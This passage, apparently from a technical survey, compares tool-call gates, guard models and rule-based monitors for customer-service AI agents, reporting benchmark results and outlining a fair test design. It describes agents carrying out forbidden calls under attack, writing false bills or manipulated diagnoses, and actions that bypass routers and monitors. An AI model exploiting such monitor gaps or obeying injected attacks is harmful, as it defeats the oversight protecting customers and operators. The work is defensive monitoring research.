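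The gates did not help in several situations. On one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts. In the retail part of the benchmark, the tools already check most of the rules, so the gates had nothing to add, and success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. That drop could be chance, but one gate also had a bug that blocked corrected calls. On another benchmark, a gate was never triggered in 200 tasks.

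The gates also fail open, so a crash in a gate's own code doesn't block legitimate work, but a spending cap needs to fail closed. The researchers tested the gates on the same 50 tasks each time and didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also improved with the gates, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that smaller experiment.

### Guard models and rule monitors on the same tasks

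No published experiment appears to compare a router check, a guard model and a tool monitor on the same tasks. A few compare two of the three, or close equivalents.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested their own rule-based monitor, LeanGuard, alongside ToolSafe, which uses the TS-Guard model described earlier, and Progent, which restricts tool calls with symbolic rules. Five small and medium-sized models each attempted 278 customer-service tasks under each arrangement.

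| Protection | Runs with a forbidden action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 72.7% |
| ToolSafe | 1.6% | 71.6% |
| Progent | 2.6% | 66.9% |
| LeanGuard, explaining its refusals | 0.0% | 70.9% |

LeanGuard's result of zero forbidden actions is guaranteed by construction, as the researchers say, because "forbidden" here means forbidden by LeanGuard's own rules. Progent also applies rules, but they differ from the ones used for grading, and it did no better than no protection. A rule-based monitor that gets a perfect score on its own rules may therefore get a poor one when graded on different rules.

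The rates for ToolSafe and Progent are both so close to the unprotected rate that the differences could be due to chance. Only 28 of the 1,390 unprotected runs (2.0%) contained a forbidden action. An experiment would need about 17,000 runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 2.0% and 1.6% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Sankar and colleagues also used a model to judge the runs against the benchmark's full written policy. It found violations in 9.7% of unprotected runs and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard. This measure is less circular but also less reliable. For example, the model flagged 18 activations of phone roaming that LeanGuard had allowed because its records showed the customer was abroad. Other violations resulted from real gaps in the rules.

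In tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. The monitor allowed no actions that changed anything in those runs. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a router. A model first writes a plan, and a program verifies that every path through the plan follows the rules. The agent then uses the plan as guidance while a monitor checks each tool call. The researchers compared runs with and without the monitor on 50 airline tasks.

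| Model | Violations with a verified plan only | Violations with the plan and the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22 | 0 |

The zeros are guaranteed by design, but the 12 and the 22 are experimental results. Some plans failed at least one check, and agents could depart from plans that passed them all. A router has the same weakness if it approves a $120 refund but leaves the refund agent to write the payment call. The monitor also raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed without a violation from 38% to 62%.

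The same study also tested a guard model and two other rule-based monitors. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 committed 11 violations without protection, 11 with the guard model, and 7 and 8 with the other monitors. He and colleagues counted all of these violations using their own system's rules and corrected some of those rules while reviewing the results, which gave their system a clear advantage.

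*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's own judgment with a separate guard. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out a forbidden call in 98.5% of attacks when it didn't know the policy and in 14.8% when the policy was in its prompt. A guard model trained for the purpose let 8.2% through. It also rejected 7.5% of legitimate requests, slightly fewer than the 8.8% rejected by the agent with the policy. The policies included limits on transfer size, which code can enforce exactly, but the paper didn't compare the guard with complete rule checks.

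### What a fair comparison would need

A router that is a model and a monitor made of code differ in both where the check happens and what makes the decision, so a fair test would vary the two separately. For the refund cap, this gives four arrangements.

| | Before the handoff | Before the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Code decides | The router's code compares the planned refund with the cap | A monitor compares the payment call with the cap |
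| A model decides | The router's model judges the request | A guard model judges the payment call |

Each arrangement would use the same agents, tasks, written rule and refund records. Differences between the columns would then measure the effect of position, and differences between the rows the effect of using code. A fifth arrangement without any check would show how often the agents cause violations.

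If the unprotected agent commits no violations, a test can't show whether a check prevents them. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared a gate with a model acting as judge and found no violations with either check or with the unprotected agent, so it could compare the checks' effects on task completion and review time but not their safety. Agents completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the gate and 57 with the judge. Reviews took an average of 1.3 seconds per normal task with the gate and 4.8 seconds with the judge. *NOMOS* (2026) is more informative because it reports requests as well as commits. With two models, agents issued the attacker's call in 42.4% and 40.7% of attacked runs, and the gate refused every such call.

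The test should take its verdicts from a source that none of the checks uses. For the cap, this could be the payment provider's ledger at the end of the month. For less exact rules, people who didn't write the checks could label the runs. *VIGIL* (2026) compares rule-based monitors with a model judge on a labelled collection of real agent runs. If the labels are independent, this avoids grading every system by one system's rules.

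The tasks also need to include actions that can bypass the router, such as direct messages between specialists and the nightly job that retries payments. If the test sends everything through the orchestrator, it can't reveal gaps in the router's coverage. *guardscope* (2026) measures coverage by comparing a control's records with the operating system's record of what the agent's programs did, then classifying each action as checked, bypassed or prevented.

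A model-based guard can miss fewer forbidden refunds by blocking more refunds of every kind. To compare model-based checks fairly, the researchers would have to set each model's threshold so that all the checks block about the same share of legitimate refunds, and then compare how many forbidden refunds get through. They would also need attackers who know which check they face, because an attack written for a router's model may have no effect on a guard that never reads the customer's email.

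The choice of rule could still decide the result in advance. Code in front of the payment function would almost certainly perform best on the refund cap. The test should therefore also include a rule such as the ban on promising compensation by email, where the guard model may be the only option.
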